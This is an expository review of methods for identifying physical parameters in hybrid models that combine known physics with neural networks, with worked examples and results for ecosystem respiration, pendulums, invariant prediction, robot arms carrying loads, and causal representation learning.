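Double machine learning is a method from econometrics for estimating one causal effect when other influences are complicated. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) set out its theory, and Cohrs and colleagues apply it to hybrid models. It requires an equation in which the unknown effect multiplies a known function of the cause and the unknown function is a separate term. Taking logarithms puts the respiration model in this form:

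log R = log Q10 · (T − Tref)/10 + log Rb(X)

Here X stands for the other measured influences and does not include temperature. The method then has six steps:

1. **Draw the causal graph and choose the controls.** The season affects both temperature and respiration, so it is a confounder. Warmth also dries the air, and dryness affects respiration. This makes dryness a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. Cohrs and colleagues control for both, because they define Q10 as the direct effect of temperature.
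2. **Predict log R from the controls**, without using temperature.
3. **Predict (T − Tref)/10 from the same controls.**
4. **Subtract the predictions from the measurements.** The residuals are the amounts by which temperature and respiration differ from their usual values for that season and dryness.
5. **Regress the respiration residuals on the temperature residuals.** The slope is log Q10.
6. **Fix Q10 and learn the base respiration.** Dividing R by the temperature factor leaves Rb, which a network can then fit in the ordinary way.

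Suppose a night is 15 °C when 10 °C would be usual, and respiration is 22% above its usual value. The temperature residual is 0.5, since the unit is 10 °C, and the respiration residual is log 1.22, or about 0.20. Dividing the respiration residual by the temperature residual gives a slope of about 0.4, which corresponds to a Q10 of about 1.5.

The models in steps 2 and 3 can be neural networks, random forests or anything else that predicts well. The modeller should train them on one part of the data and calculate the residuals on another, because a network that has memorised the noise in its training data would leave residuals that are too small there. Swapping the parts and repeating the procedure makes use of all the data.

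### Why errors in the first two fits do little harm

Neither of these fits will be perfect. Regularisation often makes a network understate real patterns, because it limits the network's flexibility. Suppose the fits leave errors a and b in the respiration and temperature residuals. Let η be the true departure of temperature from its usual value, and let θ be log Q10. With enough data, the slope in step 5 is

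(θ · average of η² + average of ab) / (average of η² + average of b²)

The errors appear only as the products ab and b². Halving both errors therefore divides the bias by about four.

A simpler method would estimate log Rb, subtract it from log R, and regress the remainder on temperature itself. An error a in the estimate of log Rb then changes the slope by the average of a·f divided by the average of f², where f is temperature measured from its mean in units of 10 °C. This bias is proportional to a, so halving the error only halves the bias. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains why double machine learning is less sensitive to such errors. The simpler method uses all the variation in temperature, including the seasonal part, while double machine learning uses only the variation that the controls do not predict. Statisticians call the resulting insensitivity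 to small errors Neyman orthogonality.

Suppose temperature has a seasonal standard deviation of 7 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C around the seasonal norm. Each fit understates the seasonal pattern by a typical amount of 0.05, which is about 5% of respiration or 0.5 °C. The true Q10 is 1.5:

| Typical error in each fit | Q10 from the simpler method | Q10 from double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
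| 0.05 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| 0.025 | 1.55 | 1.51 |

The advantage depends on some independent variation in temperature. If every night were close to the seasonal norm, the average of η² would be tiny, and even small errors in the fits could dominate the slope.

### Results for ecosystem respiration

Cohrs and colleagues first simulated respiration with a Q10 of 1.5, using temperatures measured at Neustift in Austria. They compared double machine learning with end-to-end training, which adjusts Q10 and the network's weights together. They repeated the comparison on 100 data sets of each size.

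With temperature among the network's inputs, end-to-end training gave an average Q10 between 2.1 and 2.3 at every sample size, and the wide spread between runs hardly shrank as the data grew. Each run started close to the correct value of 1.5 and moved away from it during training, so a bad starting value did not cause the error. Without temperature among the inputs, end-to-end training approached 1.5 as the data increased. Double machine learning approached it faster and varied less, and with random forests it had very little bias even on small data sets.

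The difference was larger with dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. End-to-end training without temperature as an input then substantially overestimated Q10 on small data sets and improved only slowly, while double machine learning remained accurate. In further tests in the journal version of the paper (2024), the bias from end-to-end training grew in proportion to the dropout rate. When temperature was an input, however, dropout brought the end-to-end estimates closer to 1.5, because it restricted the functions the network could learn.

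For the test on real data, they used measurements from Neustift at night, when there is no photosynthesis and the tower measures respiration alone. They trained each method with 100 random seeds:

| Method | Average Q10 | Extra respiration from 10 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, with temperature in Rb | 2.82 | 182% |
| End-to-end, without temperature in Rb | 1.32 | 32% |
| Double machine learning, random forests | 1.41 | 41% |
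| Double machine learning, neural networks | 1.41 | 41% |

The estimates in the first row fell between 2.5 and 3.5. Someone who saw only those runs might reasonably conclude that Q10 was about 3, with moderate uncertainty.

No one knows the true Q10 at Neustift. Cohrs and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study of many ecosystems, which found a Q10 of about 1.41 ± 0.1. The two results agree, which is encouraging, but the earlier study also removed seasonal confounding, so some other confounder could have biased both estimates in the same way. End-to-end training without temperature gave 1.32, which is also within the earlier study's range.

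### How much of the improvement came from excluding temperature

At Neustift, most of the change in the estimate came from removing temperature from the network's inputs, which moved it from 2.82 to 1.32. Switching to double machine learning then changed it by only 0.09. In the simulations, end-to-end training without temperature as an input also gave the right answer, given enough data. Excluding temperature solves the equifinality problem, and double machine learning makes the estimate more accurate when data are scarce or the networks are regularised.

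Double machine learning works only if temperature is excluded from the controls. If it were included, step 3 would predict temperature from itself, every residual would be zero, and the slope would be undefined. This failure is obvious, whereas end-to-end training returns a plausible number, which makes the problem harder to notice.

We cannot fully check from the data whether the exclusion is right. Suppose the true Q10 is 1.5, but base respiration also changes by a factor of 0.9 for each 10 °C of warming. Double machine learning would then estimate 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 and fit the data perfectly. If base respiration instead fell only above 25 °C, for example, the problem would be easier to notice because the residuals would not follow a straight line. The estimate of 1.35 is right for predicting the direct effect of a warmer night, but wrong for the Q10 in the original equation.

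An unmeasured confounder is a more serious problem. The seasonal controls come from potential radiation, which depends on the sun's position and not on clouds. Suppose warm nights tend to follow sunny days, and plants respire more after a sunny day because they have made more sugar. If this adds 5% to respiration on nights 5 °C warmer than usual, the estimate rises from 1.5 to 1.65. More data would narrow the uncertainty around the wrong value.

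Controlling for a mediator can also cause bias if something unmeasured affects both the mediator and respiration. Recent rain might do this, since it makes the air more humid and wets the soil. Warm air is usually dry, so a warm night with only average dryness is more likely to have followed rain. The wet soil could cause some of that night's extra respiration, but the method would attribute all of it to temperature. Leaving out dryness would avoid this problem, but the estimate would then include the effect of warmth through drying. Cohrs and colleagues state that the method assumes all relevant confounders are measured, and they recommend drawing the causal graph explicitly for this reason.

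### Separating photosynthesis from respiration

During the day, the towers measure only the net exchange of carbon dioxide, which is respiration minus photosynthesis. If an ecosystem takes up 10 units overall, photosynthesis could be 15 and respiration 5, or 18 and 8. Networks that learn both fluxes can therefore give different answers from different random starts.

Cohrs and colleagues treat photosynthesis as the direct effect of light on net exchange:

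net exchange = −LUE(X) · f(light) + respiration

LUE is the light-use efficiency, which depends on temperature, dryness and soil moisture. The last regression therefore estimates a slope that varies with these conditions, whereas the Q10 model had a single slope. The function f accounts for photosynthesis levelling off in bright light. Light also warms and dries the air, and the method counts the resulting effects as changes in respiration.

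They applied this to 36 sites and compared the results with two established methods. One fits a light-response curve to daytime data, and the other extrapolates respiration from the night. They also included an earlier neural network that learns the two fluxes together. The table gives the median agreement between methods (R²):

| Comparison | Photosynthesis | Respiration |
|---|---|---|
| Causal method and daytime method | 0.96 | 0.62 |
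| Causal method and night-time method | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Neural network and daytime method | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Neural network and night-time method | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Daytime and night-time methods | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The causal method agrees with the established methods about as well as they agree with each other, except on respiration in the daytime comparison. But none of these methods measures the true fluxes. The causal method also uses the daytime method's light curve, which accounts for some of the agreement between the two on photosynthesis.

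In simulations with known fluxes, the method's estimates of photosynthesis had an R² of 0.997 without noise and 0.92 when the noise was as large as the signal. Its respiration estimates were less accurate, with an R² of 0.94. Cohrs and colleagues calculated respiration by combining the first two fits, and the theoretical guarantee covers only the estimated effect of light, not the remainder.

A rainstorm at a dry American grassland gives a more independent check. Respiration should jump when rain reaches soil that has been dry for two months, because the water stimulates microbes. The established methods fit their curves over windows of several days, and the night-time method's estimate of respiration began rising before the rain. The estimates from the causal method and the neural network both rose when the rain arrived. This supports flexible models in general but does not favour the causal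 method over the neural network.

Another solution is to measure a related quantity as well. Cohrs and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers also trained a network to predict the faint fluorescence of leaves from its estimate of photosynthesis. The two normally rise and fall together, and adding this task made the network's results vary less between runs.

### Choosing the smallest correction

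In the respiration model, the modeller could keep temperature out of the unknown function, but it is often impossible to separate the inputs this way. For example, if the known physics of a pendulum leaves out friction, the missing force depends on the pendulum's motion, as the known forces do. The modeller then needs another rule for choosing between equally good fits.

*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) introduces APHYNITY, which adds a learned correction to the physical equations. Among all the combinations of physical model and correction that reproduce the data, it selects the one with the smallest correction. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, there is exactly one such combination. The physical parameters in that combination can still be wrong, although the paper presents uniqueness as a guarantee of recovering the proper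 ones.

The heated room is a simple counterexample. The thermostat's record fits any heat-loss coefficient k perfectly if the stray heat at an outdoor temperature of Tₒ is

G = (20k − 2,000) + (120 − k)·Tₒ

If the recorded outdoor temperatures are spread evenly between 0 and 16 °C, different rules choose different values of k:

| Rule | k (W/K) | Stray heat (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest average G² | 91 | −181 + 29·Tₒ |
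| Smallest average G², with G never negative | 100 (true) | 20·Tₒ |
| Simplest G, a constant | 120 | 400 |

Choosing the smallest correction gives the wrong k and implies that the sun removes 181 W from the room on a 0 °C day. In general, this rule finds the true k only if the product of the true missing heat and (20 − Tₒ) averages zero. That is impossible here because both factors are positive on almost every day.

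Requiring the stray heat to be non-negative corrects the estimate, but only because the sun happens to supply no heat at 0 °C. If appliances supplied a constant extra 100 W, the same constraint would give 95 W/K. The constraint is still useful because it comes from physics and rules out many wrong values.

### Choosing the simplest correction

In *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, Takeishi (2026) favors simple neural network corrections over small ones. A size penalty is easy to define when the network's output is added to the physics, but harder when the network transforms the physical model's output, for example into an image. Takeishi's method can be used with any architecture.

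It assumes that a network can compensate for a wrong physical parameter only if its weights are finely tuned. A small change to those weights would then make the predictions much worse. With the right parameter, the network has an easier task, and many nearby weights should work about as well. Such a region is called a flat minimum of the loss. Each training step looks for one as follows:

1. Find the small change to the network's weights, of a fixed maximum size, that increases the loss most.
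2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the changed weights.
3. Return to the original weights and use that gradient to update both the weights and the physical parameters.

The first step changes only the network's weights. If the loss were also flat with respect to a physical parameter, many values of that parameter would fit equally well, which is the problem the method is supposed to solve.

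Takeishi proves that minimising an idealised version of this loss identifies the correct parameter if the advantage in flatness outweighs any improvement in fit from a wrong parameter. But there is no general way to know whether a real system meets this condition. In the heated room, a constant is the simplest form of stray heat by most definitions, and it gives the wrong k, 120.

The experiments compare the method with a penalty designed for each architecture. The table gives the average error in the physical parameter, except in the last row, where higher is better:

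| Task | Penalty on the correction | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, measured angles | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
| Reaction and diffusion of two chemicals | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Pendulum, images | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Wind tunnel, real data | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Light tunnel, real data (similarity to reference values) | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The penalty did better on the first two tasks, where the correction is added to the physics. It did much worse on the nonlinear oscillator, even though the correction is added there too. The flat-minimum method did better on the remaining tasks, and its advantage is clearest in the wind tunnel, where training with neither remedy had an error of 0.70. The reference values for the two real devices come from the people who built the data sets, so they may not be the true parameters.

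On the pendulum's measured angles, the penalty gave the most accurate parameter estimate, but its prediction error was more than four times that of ordinary training. Takeishi suggests fixing the physical parameter once the method has estimated it and then retraining the network, much like the last step of double machine learning. Takeishi also says that the method does not necessarily find the correct parameter without specific assumptions about how the data arose.

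### Learning from several related systems

Another approach uses data from several systems that obey the same law with different parameters. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2024) studies models that generate data from unmeasured parameters of known physics and unmeasured inputs to a neural network that represents the missing physics.

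In their main example, the known physics is an ideal pendulum with an unknown natural frequency. The true pendulum also has friction and a periodic external force, which the network has to learn. The model receives several recordings of one pendulum, infers the network's hidden inputs from them, and then has to reproduce another recording of the same pendulum. Training repeats this for many pendulums.

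Their theorem says that data of this kind determine the hidden inputs up to a linear transformation and a constant, or more exactly, that they determine certain statistics of those inputs. The model may mix friction with the strength of the force, for example, but it cannot distort them in arbitrary nonlinear ways. The main conditions are:

- Different hidden values always produce different data.
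- The measurement noise is independent of the hidden values, and its distribution meets a mild technical condition.
- The hidden inputs follow a standard type of distribution whose parameters depend on the set of recordings.
- The data include at least d·e + 1 sufficiently different systems, where d is the number of hidden inputs and e is the number of statistics that describe each one.

The pendulum's missing physics has three parameters: the friction, the strength of the force, and its frequency. A mean and a variance describe each one, so the theorem calls for 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 systems. In the experiment, the correlation between the learned and true values passed 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off from eight onward.

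The comparison with two earlier methods also shows how little a good fit can reveal:

| Measure | APHYNITY | Earlier hybrid model | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the physical parameter | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Correlation with the true missing parameters | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on the recording used for inference | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Squared error on another recording of the same pendulum | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.069 |

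APHYNITY, the earlier hybrid model, fitted the recording it was given slightly better than the new model, but its error was 25 times larger on a recording with a different starting position. Testing on a different starting position is practical for real systems whose true parameters are unknown. The comparison is somewhat unfair to APHYNITY, because it was designed for data from one parameter setting and Ye and colleagues had to adapt it.

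They found a similar pattern in videos of a real double pendulum, where they treated the seven preceding clips as examples of the same system. All three methods reconstructed the clips about equally well, but the earlier methods' errors grew by two to three orders of magnitude when they predicted other clips. *HAPI-EP* (2026) extends the theorem to personalised models of the heart's electrical activity.

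However, the theorem covers the network's hidden inputs but not the physical parameter. Ye and colleagues argue that the physical part is less ambiguous because its form is fixed, and that identifying the neural part helps estimate the physical part. The improvement was substantial for the single pendulum but negligible for the simulated double pendulum, where the squared error fell from 0.397 to 0.385.

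A fixed form is not enough to determine a physical parameter if the network can imitate the parameter's effect, as it can in the respiration model when temperature is an input to Rb. Even data from many sites would not determine Q10 in that model, because the network could multiply base respiration by 0.75^((T − Tref)/10) everywhere, and raising every site's Q10 by a third would then leave all the fits unchanged. The prior distribution for the physical parameter in Ye and colleagues' models could select one of these solutions, but the average Q10 would then come from the prior and not from the data.

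## Separating a fixed law from changing conditions

Data from several related systems can also show which parts of a model are fixed and which depend on conditions. An environment is data recorded under one set of conditions, such as one building in one season or a robot arm carrying one load. A relation is invariant if it is the same in every environment. Physical laws keep their form when masses, friction and loads change, so a relation that changes between environments cannot be the complete law.

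Suppose the analyst of the heated room puts a light sensor on the roof. It measures the sun's brightness, B, in watts per square metre, but she doesn't know how much of that heat comes in through the windows. (The true amount is 2·B watts.) In her first record, B is 10·Tₒ. She adds a record from a cloudier season, when B is 2.5·Tₒ, and looks for a formula for the heater's power that fits both:

| Predictors | Sunny season | Cloudy season |
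|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 2,000 − 120·Tₒ | 2,000 − 105·Tₒ |
| Brightness | 2,000 − 12·B | 2,000 − 42·B |
| Both | 2,000 − 100·Tₒ − 2·B | 2,000 − 100·Tₒ − 2·B |

Only the last formula is the same in both seasons, and it gives the correct heat-loss coefficient, 100 W/K. Neither season's record alone would have been enough to find this value, because brightness and outdoor temperature always changed together within each season.

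The seasons also have to differ enough that a small error in a slope doesn't greatly change the estimate of k. If B were 9.5·Tₒ in the second season, the slopes in the first row would be 120 and 119. Measuring the second slope as 118 would lower the estimate of k from 100 to 80. With the cloudier season, the same error of 1 W/K lowers the estimate only to 98.7.

### The formal condition

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a method for finding causes. Let Y be the target variable and let X_S be a set of its possible causes. The set is invariant if, in every environment e,

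Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, εᵉ)

where the function g is always the same, and the noise ε always has the same distribution and is independent of X_S. The possible causes themselves can vary between environments in any way.

For linear models without cycles, they prove that the direct causes of Y form an invariant set if no environment intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. In the room example, these conditions allow cloudier weather but not a new thermostat setting, which changes the equation for the heater's power.

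However, an invariant set does not have to consist of direct causes. If both of the analyst's records came from identical seasons, every row of the table would be invariant. Even a formula with no predictors would be invariant, because the heater's power would have the same distribution in both records. Peters and colleagues therefore accept a variable as a cause only if it belongs to every invariant set. With identical environments, the method selects no causes, which is correct because the data cannot identify any.

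Pfister, Bauer and Peters (2018), in *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems*, apply the same idea to differential equations. They assume that the target's rate of change is the same function of its causes in every experiment, and they score each candidate equation as follows:

1. Leave out one experiment and fit the equation to the others.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the target's measurements in the experiment left out.
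3. Fit a second curve to the same measurements, but require its slope to match the equation's predictions.
4. Calculate how much larger the second curve's squared error is, as a fraction of the first curve's.

A low average score means that the equation predicts well and stays the same across experiments. The method was tested on a metabolic network with 411 measured substances and five experimental conditions. A ten-term equation chosen by nonlinear least squares fitted the data better than the invariant equation, with an average error of 0.83 compared with 0.96. But when the parameters of both equations were refitted without one experiment, the least-squares equation predicted that experiment with an error of 2.95, compared with 1.41 for the invariant one. A three-term least-squares equation did even worse (3.45), so having too many terms does not explain the failure. The test was easier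 than predicting a new experiment, because both methods had used all five conditions to choose their equations.

### Why a good fit everywhere is not enough

*Causal models for dynamical systems* (2020) notes that this kind of invariance holds when no experiment intervenes on the target. A robot that picks up a weight violates this condition, because the weight changes the function that gives its joints' acceleration in response to the motors, even though the form of the law stays the same.

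A model for such systems needs a shared part and a part for each environment. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) describes two common designs. One sums a shared function f and an environment-specific function gₑ. The other uses a single function whose parameters are the sum of a shared set and an environment-specific set. In both designs, the shared part should contain as much of the common behaviour as possible.

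But what the environments have in common can include more than the law. Suppose the analyst has no light sensor and models the heater's power in each season as

P = 2,000 − s·Tₒ + dₑ·Tₒ

where s is shared and dₑ depends on the season. Any value of s fits both seasons perfectly. If she makes the seasonal parts as small as possible, s is 112.5, halfway between the two slopes. The sun warms the room in both seasons, so its average effect ends up in the shared part. If she then takes s as the heat-loss coefficient, she will predict that an extra 500 W warms the room by 4.44 K, when the true answer is 5 K.

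The same problem affects any model that adds a fixed law f to a separate term gₑ for each environment. Adding a function to f and subtracting it from every gₑ leaves the predictions unchanged, so a perfect fit in every environment does not show that f is the true law. The analyst needs more information, such as data recorded at night.

### Invariant function learning

Gui, Li and Ji (2025), in *Discovering Physics Laws of Dynamical Systems via Invariant Function Learning*, try to extract the shared function when even the form of the environment's effect varies. In their main example, every pendulum obeys

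dω/dt = −α²·sin θ + environment term

where θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity. The environment term can represent simple friction, air resistance, a spring or a motor that adds energy. Within each environment, α and the strength of the extra term differ from one pendulum to the next. The goal is to recover the motion of an ideal pendulum without the extra term.

Their structural causal model is unusual because some of its variables are functions:

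- Common factors determine the shared function, f_c.
- The environment determines the environment function, fₑ.
- Together, f_c and fₑ determine the full rate of change, f.
- The trajectory follows from f and the starting state, plus noise.

The shared and environment functions are independent in this model, but observing a trajectory makes them dependent. For example, a spring adds −ρθ to the pendulum's equation. For small swings, sin θ is close to θ, so the trajectory determines only the sum α² + ρ. If that sum is 2.3, a larger α² implies a smaller ρ.

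Gui and colleagues use two criteria to separate the functions. The extracted function must be independent of the environment, so that nobody could use it to guess which environment the trajectory came from. Subject to that, it should carry as much information as possible about the full function f. A function that is always zero would meet the first criterion but fail the second, while f itself would fail the first.

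The method puts these criteria into practice in four steps:

1. A network reads the start of a trajectory and produces two lists of numbers, one for the shared function and one for the environment.
2. A second network turns the first list into the weights of a small network that represents f_c. It turns the sum of the two lists into the weights of another small network, which represents f.
3. Training makes both small networks fit the observed rates of change, with much less weight on the fit of f_c.
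4. A third network tries to identify the environment from the first list, and training changes that list to make it fail.

They tested this on simulated pendulums, predators and prey, and epidemics, with four environments and 800 training trajectories for each system. The test trajectories were new but came from the same four environments. The method therefore had to predict motion under a condition it had never observed, with the environment's effect removed, but it did not have to cope with a new kind of environment effect. The table gives the prediction error as a fraction of the data's standard deviation:

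| System | Full function, observed motion | Full function, ideal motion | Shared function, ideal motion | Best other method, ideal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Predators and prey | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Epidemic | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

In the epidemic, the full function predicted the observed data almost perfectly in all four environments but was useless for the ideal system. Two of the other methods look for a model that performs consistently across environments, and neither recovered the shared function well. These results are for the best models from at least 80 training settings per method. Nobody could choose the best model this way in a real application, because the ideal motion is not in the data. On the pendulum, though, more than three quarters of the new method's models beat the best results of two of the four alternatives,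 so its advantage there did not depend only on choosing the best run.

The recovered equations were less consistent. For the pendulum, the method gave −0.97·α²·sin θ, which is almost exact. For the epidemic, it gave −1.7·S·I for the change in susceptible people and +0.42·S·I for the change in infected people. The two terms should be equal and opposite, since infection only moves people between the groups. Gui and colleagues blame the mismatch on the software that converted the network into a formula. Requiring the population to stay constant would have ruled out this answer.

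They also prove that their two criteria identify the true shared function. But the proof compares candidates while holding the environment function fixed, and the data do not determine that function either. If a function is moved from one part to the other, the new split can still satisfy both criteria, as in the room example. The third training step also pushes f_c towards the law plus the average effect of the environments. The pendulum may have been a favourable case, because one environment adds energy while two remove it, so their effects partly cancel. If every environment had the same friction, the method would treat friction as part of the law.

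### A robot arm that notices a changing load

For a robot arm, mechanics already supplies the form of the law. A load changes the inertia matrix H and the potential V, and the equation of motion then determines the effect on acceleration. A Lagrangian network can therefore adapt to a new load if it receives the changes in H and V.

*Context-Aware Deep Lagrangian Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Schulze, Peters and Arenz, 2025) presents CaDeLaC, a system that infers the current conditions from a robot arm's recent motion. It summarises the last 15 time steps in a short list of numbers, called a context, and gives this to the Lagrangian network as an extra input. The network then corrects a standard engineering model of the arm.

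The robot-arm study by Lee and colleagues, from November 2026, does without the standard model. It uses a simulated seven-joint Franka Panda arm holding a small cube of unknown mass. The prediction works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the joint positions, velocities and motor torques from the last 12 time steps, or 240 milliseconds.
2. It reduces them to a context of four numbers.
3. The context scales and shifts the hidden features of the networks that output H and V.
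4. The equation of motion gives the acceleration, and the model calculates the arm's path over the next 300 milliseconds from the planned torques.

The network's weights stay fixed after training, so only the context changes when the load does. The training data consist of 318 episodes in which the joints swing back and forth, with eight cube masses from 0.1 to 2 kg. Random disturbances keep the torques from depending entirely on the arm's recent motion. Without these disturbances, the model could confuse different loads because, as with the freely swinging arm, motion alone does not determine the response to the motors.

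Training also uses the true mass and centre of mass of each cube. An extra loss trains the model to give similar contexts to episodes with similar loads, even if the arm moves differently. The model doesn't need these labels after training.

Lee and colleagues tested predictions while the arm followed a figure of eight and the cube's mass rose steadily from 0.1 to 4 kg. They measured the average distance between matching points on the predicted and true cubes after 300 milliseconds. The last column of the table shows the response gain, which is ideally 1.

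| Model | Design | Error, 0.1–2 kg (cm) | Error, 2–4 kg (cm) | Response gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Context and Lagrangian | 4.93 | 6.76 | 0.90 |
| RWM | Recurrent network | 7.45 | 11.15 | 0.75 |
| CaDM | Context, no Lagrangian | 6.06 | 11.40 | 0.65 |
| CaDeLaC | Context and Lagrangian | 8.75 | 21.41 | 0.17 |
| DeLaN | Lagrangian, no context | 6.96 | 25.78 | 0.35 |
| Neural-Fly | Coefficients refitted to recent motion | 8.05 | 22.27 | 0.84 |

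The new model was the most accurate in both ranges, and its error grew by less than 2 cm on masses absent from its training data. Its error of 5 to 7 cm is still large, since the cube is only 4.8 cm wide and the prediction covers less than a third of a second.

### Measuring the response to a different torque

To calculate the response gain, Lee and colleagues ran pairs of simulations with the same history. In one of each pair, they added between 10 and 40 N·m to the torque on one of the first three joints, in either direction. They then compared the true change in the joints' accelerations, a, with the change that the model predicted, â:

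gain = (â · a) / (a · a)

The dot product multiplies the changes joint by joint and adds the results. A gain of 0.9 means that the predicted response was 90% as large as the true one, measured in the direction of the true response. The gain doesn't measure errors in other directions. If two joints' accelerations change by 4 and 2 units and the model predicts changes of 3 and 4, the gain is (12 + 8)/(16 + 4) = 1, although both predictions are wrong.

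The gain also covers only the first 20 milliseconds. The arm has hardly moved by then, so the gravity and Coriolis forces are almost the same in both simulations. In a Lagrangian model, the difference in acceleration is then close to H⁻¹ times the difference in torque, where H is the inertia matrix. The gain therefore mainly tests the inertia matrix and barely tests how well the model predicts gravity or where the arm ends up. The test used only loads between 0.1 and 2 kg, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts responses with heavier loads. The simulated arm's own drives partly cancelled the added torque, so the models were given the resulting torque rather than the commanded torque.

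A separate comparison tested the individual forces. The simulator can calculate the true contributions of gravity and inertia to the torque on each joint. With an unseen 3 kg load, the typical errors at the shoulder joint that carries most of the weight were:

| Contribution | New model (N·m) | CaDeLaC (N·m) | DeLaN (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 2.15 | 11.29 | 9.99 |
| Inertia | 2.31 | 12.49 | 5.83 |
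| Coriolis | 1.59 | 2.15 | 1.67 |

For scale, a 3 kg weight half a metre from the joint adds about 15 N·m of torque. When the load jumped from 0.1 to 2 kg, the new model's gravity and inertia terms made 90% of the correct change within 200 milliseconds. Above 2 kg, these terms kept growing with the mass, but too slowly.

Lee and colleagues also replaced the context inferred for a 3 kg load with the average context for a 0.1 kg load, leaving everything else unchanged. The arm's predicted position drifted upwards, as if the load were lighter, and the error rose to 25.8 cm. This is good evidence that the model uses the context to represent mass. They found no similar pattern for the centre of mass, which had only about 5% as much effect on the torques in training.

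### Was it the physics or the context?

The first comparison mixes several differences. The new model has 6.5 million parameters, while CaDeLaC has fewer than 7,000, and only the new model uses the full payload labels. Further tests remove some of these differences. The table gives the error on loads of 2–4 kg from one training run of each model:

| Model | Context from recent motion | Lagrangian | Payload labels | Error (cm) |
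|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.92 |
| New model without labels | Yes | Yes | No | 9.78 |
| CaDM | Yes | No | No | 10.90 |
| RWM | Yes | No | No | 11.63 |
| CaDeLaC, enlarged | Yes | Yes | No | 16.76 |
| DeLaN, enlarged | No | Yes | No | 23.70 |

The comparison with DeLaN is the best test of the context. A smaller version of the new model, with as many parameters as the enlarged DeLaN, had an average error of 8.66 cm over three runs, compared with DeLaN's 23.70 cm. Labels can't explain most of this difference, because the full-sized model did far better than DeLaN without them. Identifying the load matters when it is heavier than any in training.

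The benefit of the physics is much less certain. Without labels, the new model beat CaDM by only 1.1 cm, which is less than the variation between runs of the full model. The Lagrangian structure did not guarantee a good response gain either, since the two Lagrangian baselines had the lowest gains.

The labels and the physics may work well together, because in another test, adding the labels to CaDM and RWM gave little or no benefit on heavy loads. The way the context enters the network also matters. When the new model received the context as an ordinary extra input, its error on heavy loads rose from 6.76 to 8.49 cm, even though it kept the Lagrangian structure and the labels. Isolating the effect of the physics would require replacing the Lagrangian equations with an ordinary network that predicts acceleration, while keeping the encoder, the labels, the size and the scaling by the context.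 Lee and colleagues did not run this comparison.

### From simulation to a real arm

The study took place entirely in simulation, with a cube fixed firmly in the gripper. It excluded episodes in which the cube slipped, which left only 33 of the 192 figure-of-eight runs. The model predicted motion but did not control the arm.

Schulze and colleagues trained the original CaDeLaC only in simulation, then used it to control a real robot arm as it picked up and moved a 3 kg weight and then a 2 kg weight. Compared with a controller that used the standard model alone, CaDeLaC reduced the error in the hand's position by 39%, while a Kalman filter that treated the load as a constant force on the hand reduced it by 21%. Lee and colleagues removed the standard model from CaDeLaC to make their comparison equal, so its poor results in that comparison don't apply to the original system.

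Sensor noise can also look like a change in the load. The Lagrangian structure guarantees physically consistent predictions for each fixed context, but it does not limit how much the context changes. *BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by filtering out rapid fluctuations and using an encoder with a mathematical limit on how strongly its output responds to changes in its input.

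They repeated the task with the two weights on a real arm and added disturbances at 5 and 10 Hz. With CaDeLaC's type of encoder, the error in joint velocity rose from 149% to 665% of the standard controller's error. With the new encoder, it rose from 88% to 116%. Without the disturbances, however, the older encoder tracked position more accurately, with 45% of the standard controller's error compared with 78% for the new encoder. Stronger filtering also delays the information that the arm has picked up something new.

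## Recovering physical variables from images and raw measurements

The robot models received joint angles and torques as numbers. A camera filming the same arm records only the colours of pixels, and no law of mechanics relates one pixel to another. Causal representation learning tries to recover the unmeasured causal variables behind raw data such as images. Most of its methods assume that the hidden variables, z, produce the measurements, x, through an unknown function:

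x = f(z)

They also assume that f is injective, which means that different values of z never produce the same x. The measurements then contain all the information about z, but do not determine it because f is also unknown.

### Why many sets of variables fit the same data

Suppose a camera photographs a lamp whose red and blue brightness vary independently. Let r and b be the two brightnesses, measured from their averages in standard deviations, and suppose both follow a normal distribution. Now define

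u = (r + b)/√2 and v = (r − b)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and normally distributed, and they determine r and b. A network that stores u and v can therefore reproduce every photograph as well as one that stores r and b. The two networks' variables differ in what happens when someone adjusts the lamp. Raising u by 1 with v fixed raises both r and b by 0.71, so changing u alone cannot change one colour without the other.

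The example uses normal distributions for simplicity, but the problem is general. If f can be any smooth, invertible nonlinear function, infinitely many sets of independent variables fit the data, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out.

Assuming that the hidden variables affect each other does not solve this. Suppose they are the outdoor temperature, Tₒ, and a heater's power, which is 2,000 − 120·Tₒ watts plus a random departure. A network could store the temperature and the departure, rather than the power, and still reproduce the data. Because the departure is independent of the temperature, the arrow from temperature to power would disappear. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) proves that observations alone cannot exclude such a solution if the network is flexible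 enough. In its experiments, however, its method tended to recover the true structure.

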